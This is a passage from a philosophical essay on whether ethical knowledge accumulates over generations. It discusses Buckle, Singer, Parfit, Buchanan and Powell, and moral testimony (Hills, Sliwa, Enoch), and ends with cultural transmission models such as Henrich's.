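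He concedes that moral science has made fewer discoveries than any other science, and attributes this to its difficulty. He says chemistry lags behind astronomy for the same reason. Mackintosh had explained the same shortage by saying that morality is easy. But intelligent people accepted slavery for a long time, which is hard to explain if moral facts are as obvious as Mackintosh thought, unless self-interest kept people from seeing them.

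According to George H. Smith's *Among My Favorites*, other liberals of the time, including W. E. H. Lecky, John Stuart Mill and Herbert Spencer, thought that justice had plainly advanced. They pointed to religious freedom, the rejection of torture and the abolition of slavery. In the preface to his *History of European Morals*, Lecky explains how morals can change even if the virtues are old. A Roman of Pliny's time, an Englishman under Henry VIII and an Englishman of Lecky's own day would all have called humanity a virtue, but different ages demand and practise it to different degrees and rank it differently among the virtues. Spencer later lost his confidence, and Smith notes that he came to describe what he called the re-barbarization of Europe.

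Buckle's old maxims also leave much undefined, including who counts as a neighbour in "Love your neighbour". Fiske thought that for the ancient Jews "Thou shalt not kill" meant only that they should not kill other Jews. A planter could hear both commandments in church every Sunday without applying them to the people he had enslaved. An army surgeon could not work out from "Love your neighbour" alone whether to treat wounded enemies. The governments that signed the Geneva Convention of 1864 agreed that armies must care for the wounded of either side.

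Buckle might say that the maxim covered everyone from the start and that later generations only drew the conclusion. But mathematicians since Euclid have added to geometry by drawing new conclusions from old axioms. If people have gradually come to count more of humanity as neighbours, as many theorists of moral progress believe, they have added to ethical knowledge in much the same way. Later generations can learn these additions quickly, as an army surgeon today can learn the rule about wounded enemies in an afternoon.

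### Whether knowledge makes people behave better

Buckle and Gray disagree about whether knowledge improves conduct. Buckle thinks it does, and that the improvement lasts because the discoveries of great men "never leave us". Gray thinks people use knowledge for war as readily as for peace. He criticises thinkers from Auguste Comte to Bertrand Russell who expected progress in science to bring progress in society, and Buckle clearly belongs with them.

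Each man's evidence also counts against the other's argument. If people have remembered the same moral truths for thousands of years, through the fall of several empires, those truths are not easily lost. Gray can answer that knowing a maxim is different from having the skill to apply it when values clash. But then people mainly lose skill and good conduct, while the principles survive. The twentieth century is a harder problem for Buckle. In 1914 some of the best-educated countries in the world went to war with one another, and their railways carried soldiers to the front.

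Gray's view fits the wars better, but Buckle is right about some evils. When a wrong depends on a mistake, people can end it by correcting the mistake, and it is unlikely to return while they remember the correction. Townspeople who no longer believe that an old woman's curse caused the plague have lost their reason to hang her. But when a wrong benefits somebody, new knowledge may not remove the motive. Two states that want the same river will still want it when they have better engineers. Many evils involve both error and self-interest. Fiske pointed out that Buckle, elsewhere in his history, blamed the persecuting clergy for ignorance but also for ambition, which better knowledge would not have removed.

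## The case that ethical knowledge does accumulate

Buckle's claim that nobody has added anything to morality for thousands of years is hard to reconcile with changes in what people consider cruel. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell retell a letter, quoted by Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in pre-Revolutionary France to her daughter. She writes as a caring grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a tax protest in the village near the family's estate on the wheel, a slow death by torture, and hanged thirteen others. She approves because she thinks this will teach people to respect governors and their wives and not to throw stones in their gardens.

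She would surely have recognised cruelty to her own grandchild. Most people who read her letter today also see cruelty in the punishment, in the flogging of slaves, and in the burning of live cats, once a popular entertainment. Philosophers who think ethical knowledge accumulates explain the change in different ways. People may have followed an argument further than she did, found rules that work better, or become safe and equal enough to care about strangers. They may also have come to understand a concept she already had.

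### Following an argument further

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who take the first step cannot know where they will end up. His model is mathematics. The people who first cut notches in a stick to keep count did not know that counting would lead to square roots and calculus. But people who count will sooner or later add, and people who share out nuts will find that some numbers do not divide evenly, which leads them to fractions. Historical accident determines when and where someone makes each discovery, but Singer thinks the discovery itself follows from the use of numbers.

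Ethics begins, in his account, when people ask one another for reasons. A woman takes someone else's nuts but objects when anyone takes hers, and her neighbours ask what makes the two cases different. Answering that she gains from the first and loses from the second will not persuade them. If she says that a great warrior deserves more nuts, she may only be serving herself, but she has committed herself to giving just as many to any warrior as good as she is, and to accepting fewer when her strength fails.

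Justifying conduct within a tribe doesn't require its members to think about outsiders, and Singer admits that a tribe will often do better by ignoring them. But he argues that impartial justification has a logic of its own, and that people who accept it find it hard to say why it should apply only within the tribe. Plato argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks or raze their houses, but he allowed them to do both to non-Greeks. Later moralists extended moral concern to all human beings. Animal Ethics' *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004) reproduces a passage in which Singer argues that the circle should keep expanding until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

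He writes that each new application of reasoning becomes territory "bequeathed to future generations" unless opposing forces crush it. He expects long periods without progress, followed by a sudden advance that becomes the base for the next, as a useful mutation does in biology. A society could lose such a gain by silencing the people who ask for reasons. Athens silenced Socrates, though his example has outlasted the customs he questioned.

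Singer's best example of a moral gain that was lost and recovered comes from inheritance law. In many parts of Europe, the state used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The French National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 because it conflicted with human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Code Napoléon limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave the same right in return, and in 1819 France dropped that condition. Singer credits impartial reasoning, but a government that wanted foreign merchants to settle and invest would also have had a self-interested reason to pass the same law.

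If someone had asked the grandmother why nobody should hurt her grandchild, she would probably have said that it would cause terrible pain. That reason also applies to the man on the wheel, the slave and the cat. She could object that the man on the wheel is different because he is a rebel. Singer replies that such a principle is either her own preference, which should count for no more than the man's preferences, or a claim about moral truths that exist independently of living beings. Singer finds such truths mysterious and concludes that only the equal consideration of interests has a rational basis. So he is not a moral realist in this book, but he does think any rational being could reach the same conclusion.

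The weak point in Singer's argument is that the man on the wheel had no part in the conversation. Singer asks what morality a group of reasoning people should adopt together, and treats what is rational for one person to do as a separate question. His argument therefore applies most strongly to people who already have to justify themselves to those they harm, and French aristocrats did not. Feeling may also contribute more to moral progress than argument does. *Is There Progress in Morality?* finds an account based on the education of the sentiments more plausible than the rationalist one. If so, the parallel with mathematics is weaker, because a student can learn a proof in an hour, while every child needs years to acquire sympathy for strangers.

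### Agreement as evidence

The English philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people had barely begun to reason freely about ethics. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, quotes the last paragraph of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit blames belief in God for holding back moral reasoning. Parfit wrote that a majority had begun to disbelieve openly so recently that nobody could predict whether people would come to agree in ethics as they do in mathematics, and that it was "not irrational to have high hopes". The London Review of Books' *On What Matters*, a review of his later work, quotes his description of non-religious ethics as "the youngest and the least advanced" of the sciences. If Parfit is right, the lack of moral discoveries is what one would expect of a subject that has only just started, and need not mean, as Buckle thought, that there was nothing to discover.

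Parfit expected arguments and principles to build up in ethics as they do in a science. In *On What Matters* he tried to show that three rival schools of moral philosophy lead to the same principles, like climbers going up different sides of one mountain. All three do seem to condemn punishment on the wheel. A Kantian would object that the authorities used the man merely as a means of frightening his neighbours, and a consequentialist that they could have kept order with far less suffering. A contractualist would say that the villagers could not rationally agree to a rule that allowed it. Parfit wrote that if people cannot resolve their deep disagreements, they have reason to doubt that there are any true moral principles. An authority that closed these questions again would also stop the subject from growing, even if people could still read the existing books.

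Rosen doubts much of this. Mainstream Christianity has taught that people can recognise by their own reason the good that God commands, and Catholic moralists borrowed freely from Aristotle, so religion did not obviously prevent moral reasoning. Leo XIV's account of how the Church came to condemn slavery describes moral learning within a religion. Secular people also disagree about life and death, justice and equality. People in the ancient world agreed that slavery was justifiable about as widely as people now agree that it is wrong. Rosen calls this change a huge moral improvement, but he points out that agreement may not have increased.

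Rosen also sees a difference between ethics and climate science, where experts can be confident although much of the public disbelieves them. Climate scientists can test their theories, whereas Parfit relies on intuitions about what people have reason to do. Rosen asks how, if some people's intuitions are clouded, anyone could tell whose.

Huemer has a partial answer, because his argument rests on the direction in which many societies have moved rather than on how many people agree at one time. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, classifies it as an inference to the best explanation, which is that liberal values are true. On this view, societies accumulate true moral beliefs. If societies with good information and open debate moved away from those beliefs, that would be a loss and would weaken the argument. The end of judicial torture in countries with different religions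 and histories is the kind of evidence that supports it.

Huemer's inference works only if the countries did not simply copy one another. For two centuries the most liberal states were also among the richest and best armed, and other countries may have adopted their morals along with technology such as railways. Conquest can also spread a moral code, whether or not the code is true. Huemer's case is therefore strongest where people arrived at a reform independently, or pushed it through against the interests of the powerful.

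### Rules that repair a problem

Kitcher treats ethics as a social technology for repairing altruism failures, which can work whether or not liberal values are true. Albersmeier summarises Kitcher's idea of progress as an increase in how well the rules work. Each generation passes its rules to the next, as builders pass techniques to their apprentices. People learn the rules as children, find out where they cause trouble, and change them.

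A rule that lets landlords torture villagers who protest leaves the villagers' wants unmet and gives them a reason to revolt. A rule against torture removes part of that problem. A rule against flogging slaves also removes part of a problem, though abolishing slavery removes far more. People would lose their knowledge of which rules solve such problems if they dropped a rule while the problem it solved remained, as when a government closes its courts and families go back to avenging their own dead. Such a loss is fairly easy to spot because the old trouble returns.

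Kitcher's account has more difficulty explaining why it was progress to stop burning cats. Cats cannot rebel, so if morality exists to keep a group of people working together, burning cats may not create a problem for morality to solve. Kitcher could say that ignoring any creature's wants is a failure of altruism, but that would widen the purpose of morality, and he would need a reason to call the wider purpose better. Slavery raises a similar difficulty when slaves are too closely guarded to rebel, since a society can run smoothly on their labour.

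Buchanan and Powell object more generally to defining moral progress by morality's function. People have often been wrong about what morality requires, and anyone who decides its purpose now assumes they have avoided their predecessors' mistakes.

### Security and threat

Buchanan and Powell study inclusivist morality, which rejects the idea that race, nationality or species settles whether someone matters morally. They explain its growth by comparing people with water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Hostility to outsiders may likewise develop where people meet signs of danger from other groups, such as raids, infection or competition for scarce food, and recede where they do not. They add that a dial may be a better image than a switch, since a morality can include more people or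 fewer.

Buchanan and Powell support the model with evidence that early humans traded over long distances, and that hunter-gatherers commonly marry outside their groups and make alliances, which rigid hostility to outsiders would have prevented. But safety only makes wider concern possible. A merchant can deal peacefully with foreigners for years and care only about their money. Wider concern also requires cultural inventions, such as the idea of natural rights. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions.

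On this account, people hand down moral ideas and institutions, together with the security that lets them act on these. They can keep the ideas but lose the institutions and security. Buchanan and Powell predict that gains will erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people wrongly believe they have, and some leaders have an interest in spreading that belief. Fear can also create a real threat, as when one group arms in self-defence, its neighbours take this for aggression and arm too, and each then has good reason to fear the other.

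Buchanan and Powell's most telling example is a manual that instructed schoolteachers in Nazi Germany to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Nazi propaganda meanwhile depicted Jews as rats and bacilli. Buchanan and Powell take such language as evidence that most people already believed that humans deserve consideration, since propagandists would otherwise not have needed to deny that their victims were human.

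On this view, cruelty depends partly on who has to listen to whom. The grandmother never had to answer the villagers as equals, and Tocqueville thought such callousness could not survive once that degree of inequality had gone. The Nazi case suggests he was too hopeful, since fear and contempt can also make people callous. The model also makes sense of Gray's example of American torture. An attack had recently made Americans feel threatened, so prisoners from another group would be expected to lose their protection.

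That is an advantage over Gray's bare statement that gains can vanish, because it predicts when they will. But Buchanan and Powell also concede a good deal to him, writing that the recent trend towards inclusion "is not inevitable or perhaps even probable". *Butchering Benevolence* argues that they give too much ground to evolutionary conservatives, who think inherited psychology sets tight limits on how inclusive morality can become. The story about early humans is also partly guesswork, and Buchanan and Powell claim only to have found some necessary conditions.

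It is also unclear how much of this is knowledge. People who become kinder because food is plentiful have not necessarily learned anything. Buchanan and Powell say that if Europeans stopped killing one another only because kings punished murder and markets rewarded good behaviour, the change was an improvement but not moral progress in the robust sense. Robust moral progress requires people to exercise moral capacities, for instance by coming to believe that killing a stranger is wrong. Their account therefore supports the accumulation of ethical knowledge only where security gave people the chance to learn something, rather than merely changing their incentives.

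### Old concepts and new cases

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, the American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams (1999) describes such learning as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have. Practices progress when people apply that deeper understanding to their behaviour or institutions. She can agree with Buckle that the great moral ideas are old while denying that people have always understood them. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) explains, she thinks all such progress is local. A society can become freer by some conception of freedom, but it makes no sense to ask whether the world has become better in every respect.

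Cruelty fits this account especially well. The grandmother and a modern reader could probably agree that cruelty means making someone suffer without good reason, but they differ over whose suffering to notice and which reasons are good enough. An abolitionist who described a flogging had to persuade her readers to call the planter cruel, a word they already used for a man who beat his child.

A child who learns today that whipping people is cruel inherits the result of that campaign without having to repeat it. Later generations could lose that result and still remember the word "cruel". When an official gives torture a milder name, or a government calls mass murder "cleansing", people come to see fewer acts as cruel, even though they can still define cruelty correctly. One sign of this loss would be people calling only their enemies cruel.

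Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes Moody-Adams's view that changes in social practice apply insights people already had. A change in practice can certainly come first. People who have never seen a public execution may find the idea unbearable just because they are not used to it, whatever led their ancestors to end such executions.

Others doubt that old concepts are enough. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Matthew Congdon studies concepts that people have developed only recently, including genocide and sexual harassment. Buchanan and Powell also count sexual harassment as a new concept, one that lets victims say what was wrong with how they were treated. Moody-Adams could answer that people made it out of older ideas such as coercion and humiliation. Either way, people have more moral concepts than they did, which makes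 it harder to maintain that later generations added nothing.

These explanations can all be partly true. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, proposes a pluralist account of moral progress, and the history of slavery alone seems to require one. But the explanations predict different responses to moral argument in a frightened society. If Singer is right, its citizens will still be moved by an argument against torturing prisoners, whereas if Buchanan and Powell are right, the argument will have little effect on many of them until they feel safe.

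### Whether any path that ended with us would look like progress

All these philosophers count the change in attitudes to the wheel and the whip as an improvement, and so do nearly all their readers, who grew up after it. But a society that had learned to enjoy public torture would presumably see its own change in attitudes as an improvement too. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates this problem with two characters from one of his dialogues. Obert believes in moral progress and points to democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that if you measure progress only by distance from your own views, even a random walk will look like inevitable progress.

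Simple arithmetic supports Subhan's point. If a society's morality takes one random step left or right in each of 100 generations, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from its final position is the square root of the number of steps left. That distance is 10 steps at the start, about 7 at the halfway point, 5 with 25 generations to go and 1 just before the end. Historians in the last generation, judging by their own morality, would see their ancestors getting closer to the truth, and faster in recent times, even though every step was random.

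Yudkowsky considers the reply that people do not think themselves perfect. He is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and can easily imagine a later civilisation that regards them as people and condemns his own. He concludes that this modesty, even if sincere, does not show that earlier changes were improvements. He also asks how people who had no notion that democracy was good could have invented it. On the accounts above, this is possible because people can follow an argument without foreseeing its conclusion, or adopt a rule to end a quarrel and discover its other benefits only later.

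It is hard to tell whether moral change has a direction. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests counting how often societies reversed a moral judgement, since a random walk should turn back more often than a process with a direction. The test is sensible, but a society could pass it by moving steadily in the wrong direction.

Another reader proposes consistency as a standard, and asks whether people now hold fewer circular preferences. This does not favour modern values as such, because a Roman could also be embarrassed to find that he contradicted himself. Moody-Adams's account allows a similar test, which is whether a society has become less cruel by a concept of cruelty that its ancestors shared. But as the reader admits, checking for consistency can show that something in a person's ethics is wrong without showing how to correct it. A landlord who realises that he treats peasants worse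 than his dogs can become consistent either by beating the dogs or by treating the peasants better.

Correcting errors of fact does give moral change a direction. Suppose people have always believed that beings with minds like theirs deserve equal treatment, and then learn that a group they had enslaved has such minds. They have improved by their own earlier standard. Such errors could persist because injustice produces evidence that seems to justify it. Buchanan and Powell point out that when a society denies women or people of colour all but the most basic schooling, they have little chance to show their abilities, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they are less able. But this reply covers only part of the change, since the grandmother already knew that the wheel hurt, and it comes close to Buckle's view that all the new knowledge was factual.

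Another reply is that moral changes can win the support of people who lost by them. Few descendants of slaveholders want slavery back, though their families might have stayed rich under it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned the new morality as children, just as a conquered people's grandchildren may endorse the conqueror's religion. People who changed their minds as adults, against their own interests, provide better evidence. John Newton, for example, captained slave ships before he wrote against the trade. But adults have also converted to fascism, so the strength of this evidence depends on how they came to change their minds.

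Buchanan and Powell make that their test. They trust a moral judgement more if the people who made it had good information, heard the other side, knew of alternatives and had some protection against known biases. They also want people to argue on equal terms, since those who gain from an injustice tend to misjudge its victims. The grandmother fails nearly all of these conditions, and none of them concerns the content of her views. A critic can object that equality is itself a modern value, but the requirement can be quite modest. Someone who has listened to the villagers knows something about the punishment that she did not. Buchanan and Powell treat even judgements made in good conditions as provisional and expect later generations to correct some of them.

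None of this proves that moral change has been for the better, but the objection is just as much a problem for those who deny that moral gains accumulate. Gray needs a standard to count the return of torture as a loss, and Benedict needs one to say that there is a moral treasury people can refuse. A thorough sceptic could say that there was never any ethical knowledge to keep or lose, but neither Gray nor Benedict believes that.

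## Whether moral knowledge can be handed on

If ethical knowledge exists, later generations can build on it only if they don't have to work it all out again. People pass on material knowledge largely by trusting one another. A nurse who gives the standard dose of a drug has not repeated the trials, and the chemist who made the drug did not measure the atomic weights he used. Moral testimony is another person's word that something is right or wrong, taken as a reason to believe it. Some philosophers think adults should not form their moral beliefs this way. If they are right, each person has to work out again what earlier generations learned about morality.

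The counting device gives an idea of how much that would matter. Suppose a person can make ten discoveries in a lifetime, and working through an inherited discovery takes a tenth as long as making a new one. Someone who inherits 50 discoveries spends half her life catching up and has time to add only five. Someone who inherits 100 spends her whole life catching up and adds nothing. The stock follows the same curve as it does with a retention share of 0.9, although nobody has forgotten anything. People could avoid the limit by each mastering part of the stock, but only if they took one another's word for the rest.

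### Eleanor and her friend

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) quotes the standard example, which comes from the British philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend whose judgement is usually sound, and takes the friend's word that people should not eat meat. Many readers find this disturbing, and would presumably find it no better if she had asked an AI. But Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that nobody would object if Eleanor took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

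Hills rejects the explanation that moral knowledge cannot be passed on by word of mouth. Some moral knowledge is know-how, such as how to be kind without being patronising, and, like riding a bicycle, it is hard to learn from a lecture. But a person can learn the proposition that one should be kind and not patronising by hearing it from someone else.

Robert Hopkins thinks the trouble lies in using the knowledge. In his view, Eleanor has no right to hold a moral belief until she is aware of the reasons for it. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) describes a problem this raises for moral realists. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should know them better than others do, and relying on those people should seem no odder than relying on a geographer. McGrath also doubts that anyone could reliably identify such people.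 A farmer can compare last week's forecasts with last week's weather, but he can check a moral adviser's answers only by doing his own moral reasoning.

Hills's own explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong and being able to apply the reasons to new cases. If eating meat is wrong and her friend is reliable, Eleanor knows that it is wrong. To understand why, she would have to see what makes it wrong. Suppose the reason is that farming makes animals suffer badly for a small pleasure. Hills lists six abilities that understanding involves, and in Eleanor's case they would be these:

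1. She can follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong.
2. She can explain it in her own words.
3. When she learns about the suffering, she can conclude that eating meat is wrong.
4. She can draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as fur from caged mink.
5. When someone tells her that eating meat is wrong, she can give the suffering as the reason.
6. When someone tells her that wearing fur is wrong, she can find the right reason there too.

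People develop these abilities through practice, and Eleanor's friend gave her none of them. Hills thinks the abilities matter because they help a person judge other cases correctly, and because morally worthy action means doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right acts rightly, but Hills thinks his action has no moral worth.

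This case against moral testimony is compatible with much of what ethical knowledge needs in order to accumulate. Eleanor ends up with a true belief and good grounds for it, and the shopkeeper's customers get their money. Hills also accepts that children may rely on testimony, and that some adults should because their own judgement is too biased or poor. Physics accumulates even though a student who copies a formula from a textbook may know it without understanding it.

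Eleanor runs into difficulty when a friend later offers her a fur coat and she has to ask again. A generation of people like her would keep all the moral knowledge it inherited but add nothing to it, much like the priestly families Turgot described. So if Hills is right, a society can keep its moral knowledge by taking it on trust, but can extend it only if some of its members understand it.

### Bias, experience and the risk to others

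Paulina Sliwa thinks that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. She argues that people rely on it all the time when they ask for moral advice, often for good reasons. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, to pay more towards the wedding. They ask a friend because they stand to gain and don't trust their own view of what is fair.

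Hills would say that taking advice differs from taking testimony, because someone who takes advice weighs it and then makes up her own mind. Sliwa replies that Tom and Sara may need to avoid further reflection, since they could reason their way back to the answer they wanted. This reply also has some force for the history of ethics. A slaveholder who insisted on working out for himself whether slavery was wrong was a poor judge, and he would have done better to believe an abolitionist.

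People also ask for moral advice because someone else is better at making a particular distinction. Sliwa compares telling a fair arrangement from an unfair one to reading an X-ray, since a doctor has to see many X-rays before she can tell disease from harmless blotches. Hills and Sliwa both discuss Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones argues that he should accept his female housemates' judgement even when he cannot see the sexism himself, and Sliwa adds that deferring to them may gradually teach him to see it.

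Sliwa attributes the unease about Eleanor's case to disagreement among thoughtful people about eating meat. If Eleanor had asked a different reliable friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. The owner of a painting that may be a Monet is in the same position when experts disagree about it, so the problem isn't specific to morality. In other troubling cases, the fault is the ignorance that led the person to ask. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child ought to know already, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask.

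Sliwa's explanation would narrow the asymmetry claim. If disagreement is what blocks testimony, people can take moral results on trust once opinion has settled, as they do in science, and only the disputed ones need fresh work. However, settled opinion can be wrong, and people who take it on trust inherit the error, as a young Athenian would have done by trusting his elders about slavery.

McGrath's point about checking is stronger when applied to many generations than to one conversation. Sliwa replies that Eleanor has no independent check on her own moral judgement either, so the lack of one gives her no reason to prefer it to her friend's. This seems right for Eleanor. But a mistake in an engineer's table of the strength of steel will probably bring down a bridge eventually, and engineers will look for the cause. A mistaken moral belief can pass from parents to children for a thousand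 years if the people it harms cannot make themselves heard.

The philosopher David Enoch goes further than Sliwa and argues in *Moral Deference* that people are sometimes morally required to defer. He starts from the premise that, other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose a manager has to decide whether it would be fair to dismiss an employee. She gets such cases right seven times in ten, and a colleague nine times in ten. She may learn something by deciding for herself instead of deferring, but she raises the employee's risk of suffering an injustice from 10 percent to 30 percent.

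Enoch grants that moral deference is "fishy", and traces this to the emotions that normally accompany moral judgement, which concern particular good and bad things. A woman who visits a sick friend because she is worried about him seems a better friend than one who visits because a reliable source told her it was right. The second woman's feelings are open to criticism, but that gives her no reason to stay at home.

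Moral testimony usually conveys more than the bare verdict that an action is wrong. Jones and Schroeter (2014) observe in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that people feel less uneasy about someone who accepts that an action is wrong because it is unjust than about someone who accepts only that it is wrong. A word such as "unjust" or "cruel" gives part of the reason, so a child who learns to call flogging cruel learns some of the abolitionists' argument along with their conclusion.

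Philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with relying on moral testimony. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, claims that all the major accounts of the problem fail, although she defends a moderate suspicion of such testimony herself. But Hills and Sliwa agree that people can gain moral knowledge from others' testimony, which is enough to refute the view that everyone must start again from nothing.

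### Practical wisdom

The abilities on Hills's list take practice, and Aristotle tried to explain why the practice takes so long. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.8 he says that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects a young person to have practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. Practical wisdom concerns particulars as well as general truths, and people learn particulars through experience, which takes time. A man may know that heavy water is bad to drink but not notice that the water in front of him is heavy. Similarly, a boy can know that he ought to be generous without seeing that his expensive present will embarrass a poorer friend.

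Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, uses almost the same observation to support a very different view. Mathematics has prodigies such as Srinivasa Ramanujan and Terence Tao, but no child has written a book like Kant's *Groundwork* or Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Jones argues that if people discovered moral truths by intuition, some gifted children should have discovered them on their own. He takes the lack of moral prodigies as a sign that everyone depends on instruction, and he thinks philosophers should seriously consider whether testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. If so, people would rely on others more for their ethics than for their mathematics.

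Aristotle's explanation seems better for judgement. A sheltered fifteen-year-old may have heard every moral rule her parents know and still misread the people around her. But neither explanation distinguishes ethics from other subjects, because history and diplomacy have no child prodigies either.

Aristotle says in the same chapter that a boy can become a mathematician but not a natural scientist, because the principles of natural science, like those of ethics, come from experience. Yet natural science has accumulated, and so has surgery, even though every surgeon must learn to cut and stitch. Instruments help to explain how, since each new radiologist has to learn the skill from the beginning but can use X-ray machines that already exist.

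Some moral institutions work similarly. A judge whose brother is accused of theft would need remarkable wisdom to try him fairly. The rule that she must hand the case to a colleague makes that wisdom unnecessary, and a judge can follow it on her first day.

Aristotle points to one real difference between practical wisdom and craft. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5 he says that a deliberate mistake is better than an accidental one in a craft, but worse in matters of practical wisdom. A potter who deliberately spoils a pot shows no lack of skill, while a man who deliberately betrays a friend shows that he lacks practical wisdom, since it includes wanting the right things. A student who cares only about money can still become an excellent surgeon, but a teacher of ethics has to change what such a student wants, which is much harder. This difference concerns character, where the asymmetry claim was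 already strongest.

### Copying without understanding

A body of skills can grow over generations even though each person must practise them afresh. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) compares moral knowledge to knowledge of a language, since both consist largely of abilities. People can speak grammatically without being able to say what would be ungrammatical, and can act bravely without thinking about cowardice. Every child learns her mother tongue from scratch, yet languages keep many of their words for centuries and gain new ones.

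The American psychologist Michael Tomasello explains this kind of growth by the ratchet effect, named after the device that lets a wheel turn forward but not backward. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), he argues that chimpanzees invent useful techniques but mostly learn from one another what result is possible, then find their own way to it. An improvement in method therefore tends to be lost when its inventor dies. Human children copy the method itself, so later inventors can improve on it.

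In an experiment published in 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten had young chimpanzees and children of three and four watch someone take a reward out of a puzzle box, using some actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the learners could see that these actions were useless, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, while the children still copied them. The chimpanzees were more efficient, but a learner who drops every step she cannot see the point of will also drop some that matter.

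In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon remove the cyanide from bitter manioc by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it and leaving it to stand for days. Boiling alone takes away the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who kept only the steps she understood might stop there, which would slowly poison her family over many years. If cooks insisted on seeing the reason for each step themselves, this knowledge would be lost.

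Faithful copying also requires enough people. In a model that he published in 2004, Henrich supposes that every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but now and then one does better than the model. He finds that

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. More learners mean more chances that one of them will surpass the model. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 616 learners to keep its skill from declining. If the skill is harder to copy and α is ten times β, it needs about 12,400.

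Henrich used the model to explain why the Tasmanians, a few thousand people cut off from mainland Australia by rising seas, apparently gave up bone tools and fishing. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence does not support explaining such changes by population size. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a group could lose a skill than for explaining what happened in Tasmania.

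In ethics, the model implies that rules are easier to hand on than judgement. A child can repeat "never buy or sell a person" perfectly after hearing it once, so α is close to zero and almost any adult can teach it. Knowing when honesty becomes cruelty is much harder to copy, and learners also have to recognise who is good at it. If they cannot and choose their teachers at random, the ln N term drops out of the equation, and with α at seven times β, skill declines regardless of population size. McGrath's doubt about finding moral experts therefore matters a great deal for judgement but hardly at all for simple rules.

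Societies can hand on rules in several ways without any adult deferring to an expert. Parents tell toddlers not to be greedy and not to hurt the cat, and Jones points to easily remembered proverbs and stories, such as Aesop's fables. Children begin to pass rules on very early. In a 2008 study by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello, three-year-olds who had just learned a game protested when a puppet played it wrongly. A written law keeps the same wording from one generation to the next, and it restrains even people who have never thought about its purpose. Rituals can also prompt people to renew their understanding. At the Passover meal, Jewish families retell the escape from slavery in Egypt, the youngest child asks the questions, and each person is supposed to see himself as having come out of Egypt.

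People can still reject the moral knowledge they inherit, as Benedict insists, but they do not have to rediscover it. Most adults who believe that slavery is wrong first accepted this on trust and learned the reasons later. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* treats deference as a necessary part of moral education.

The methods that pass on good norms preserve bad ones just as well. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and mothers who had suffered from the practice taught it to their children. Faithful copying can preserve a moral belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

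### Rules and judgement

The doctor whose dying patient asks for the truth inherits more moral knowledge than the asymmetry claim suggests. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten said they usually did not tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey that Dennis Novack and colleagues published in 1979, 97 percent said they preferred to tell them. A doctor who trained after that change could learn in a single lecture that patients are entitled to know. A doctor in 1961 had to reach that conclusion against the practice of nearly all his colleagues.

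Hard cases can become rules in this way, and prohibitions and institutions then pass fairly easily to people who had no part in making them. But the rule that patients are entitled to the truth does not settle whether to tell a frightened man tonight or wait until his daughter arrives, or how to answer if he asks and then looks away. A senior colleague can let a young doctor watch such conversations and discuss them with her afterwards. This shortens her training, but she still has to learn through practice, as will the doctor who comes after her.

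## What the historical record shows about keeping moral gains

If people pass on rules more easily than judgement, gains in law should last longer than gains in conduct. The historical record allows a rough test of this prediction and of the broader claim that every generation starts again.

### What each side should expect to find

If every generation starts over, how well it behaves depends on its own efforts and circumstances rather than its parents' achievements, and gains would vanish about as often as they lasted. If gains accumulate, reversals should be rarer than advances and start from a higher level, so that a society that slips back still ends up above where its great-grandparents stood.

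How far societies fall is better evidence than how often they fall. In the counting device, a society that keeps nine tenths of its inheritance eventually stops growing at 100 units. If its luck varied after that, it would have about as many bad generations as good ones, and anyone who only counted them would wrongly conclude that it started over each generation.

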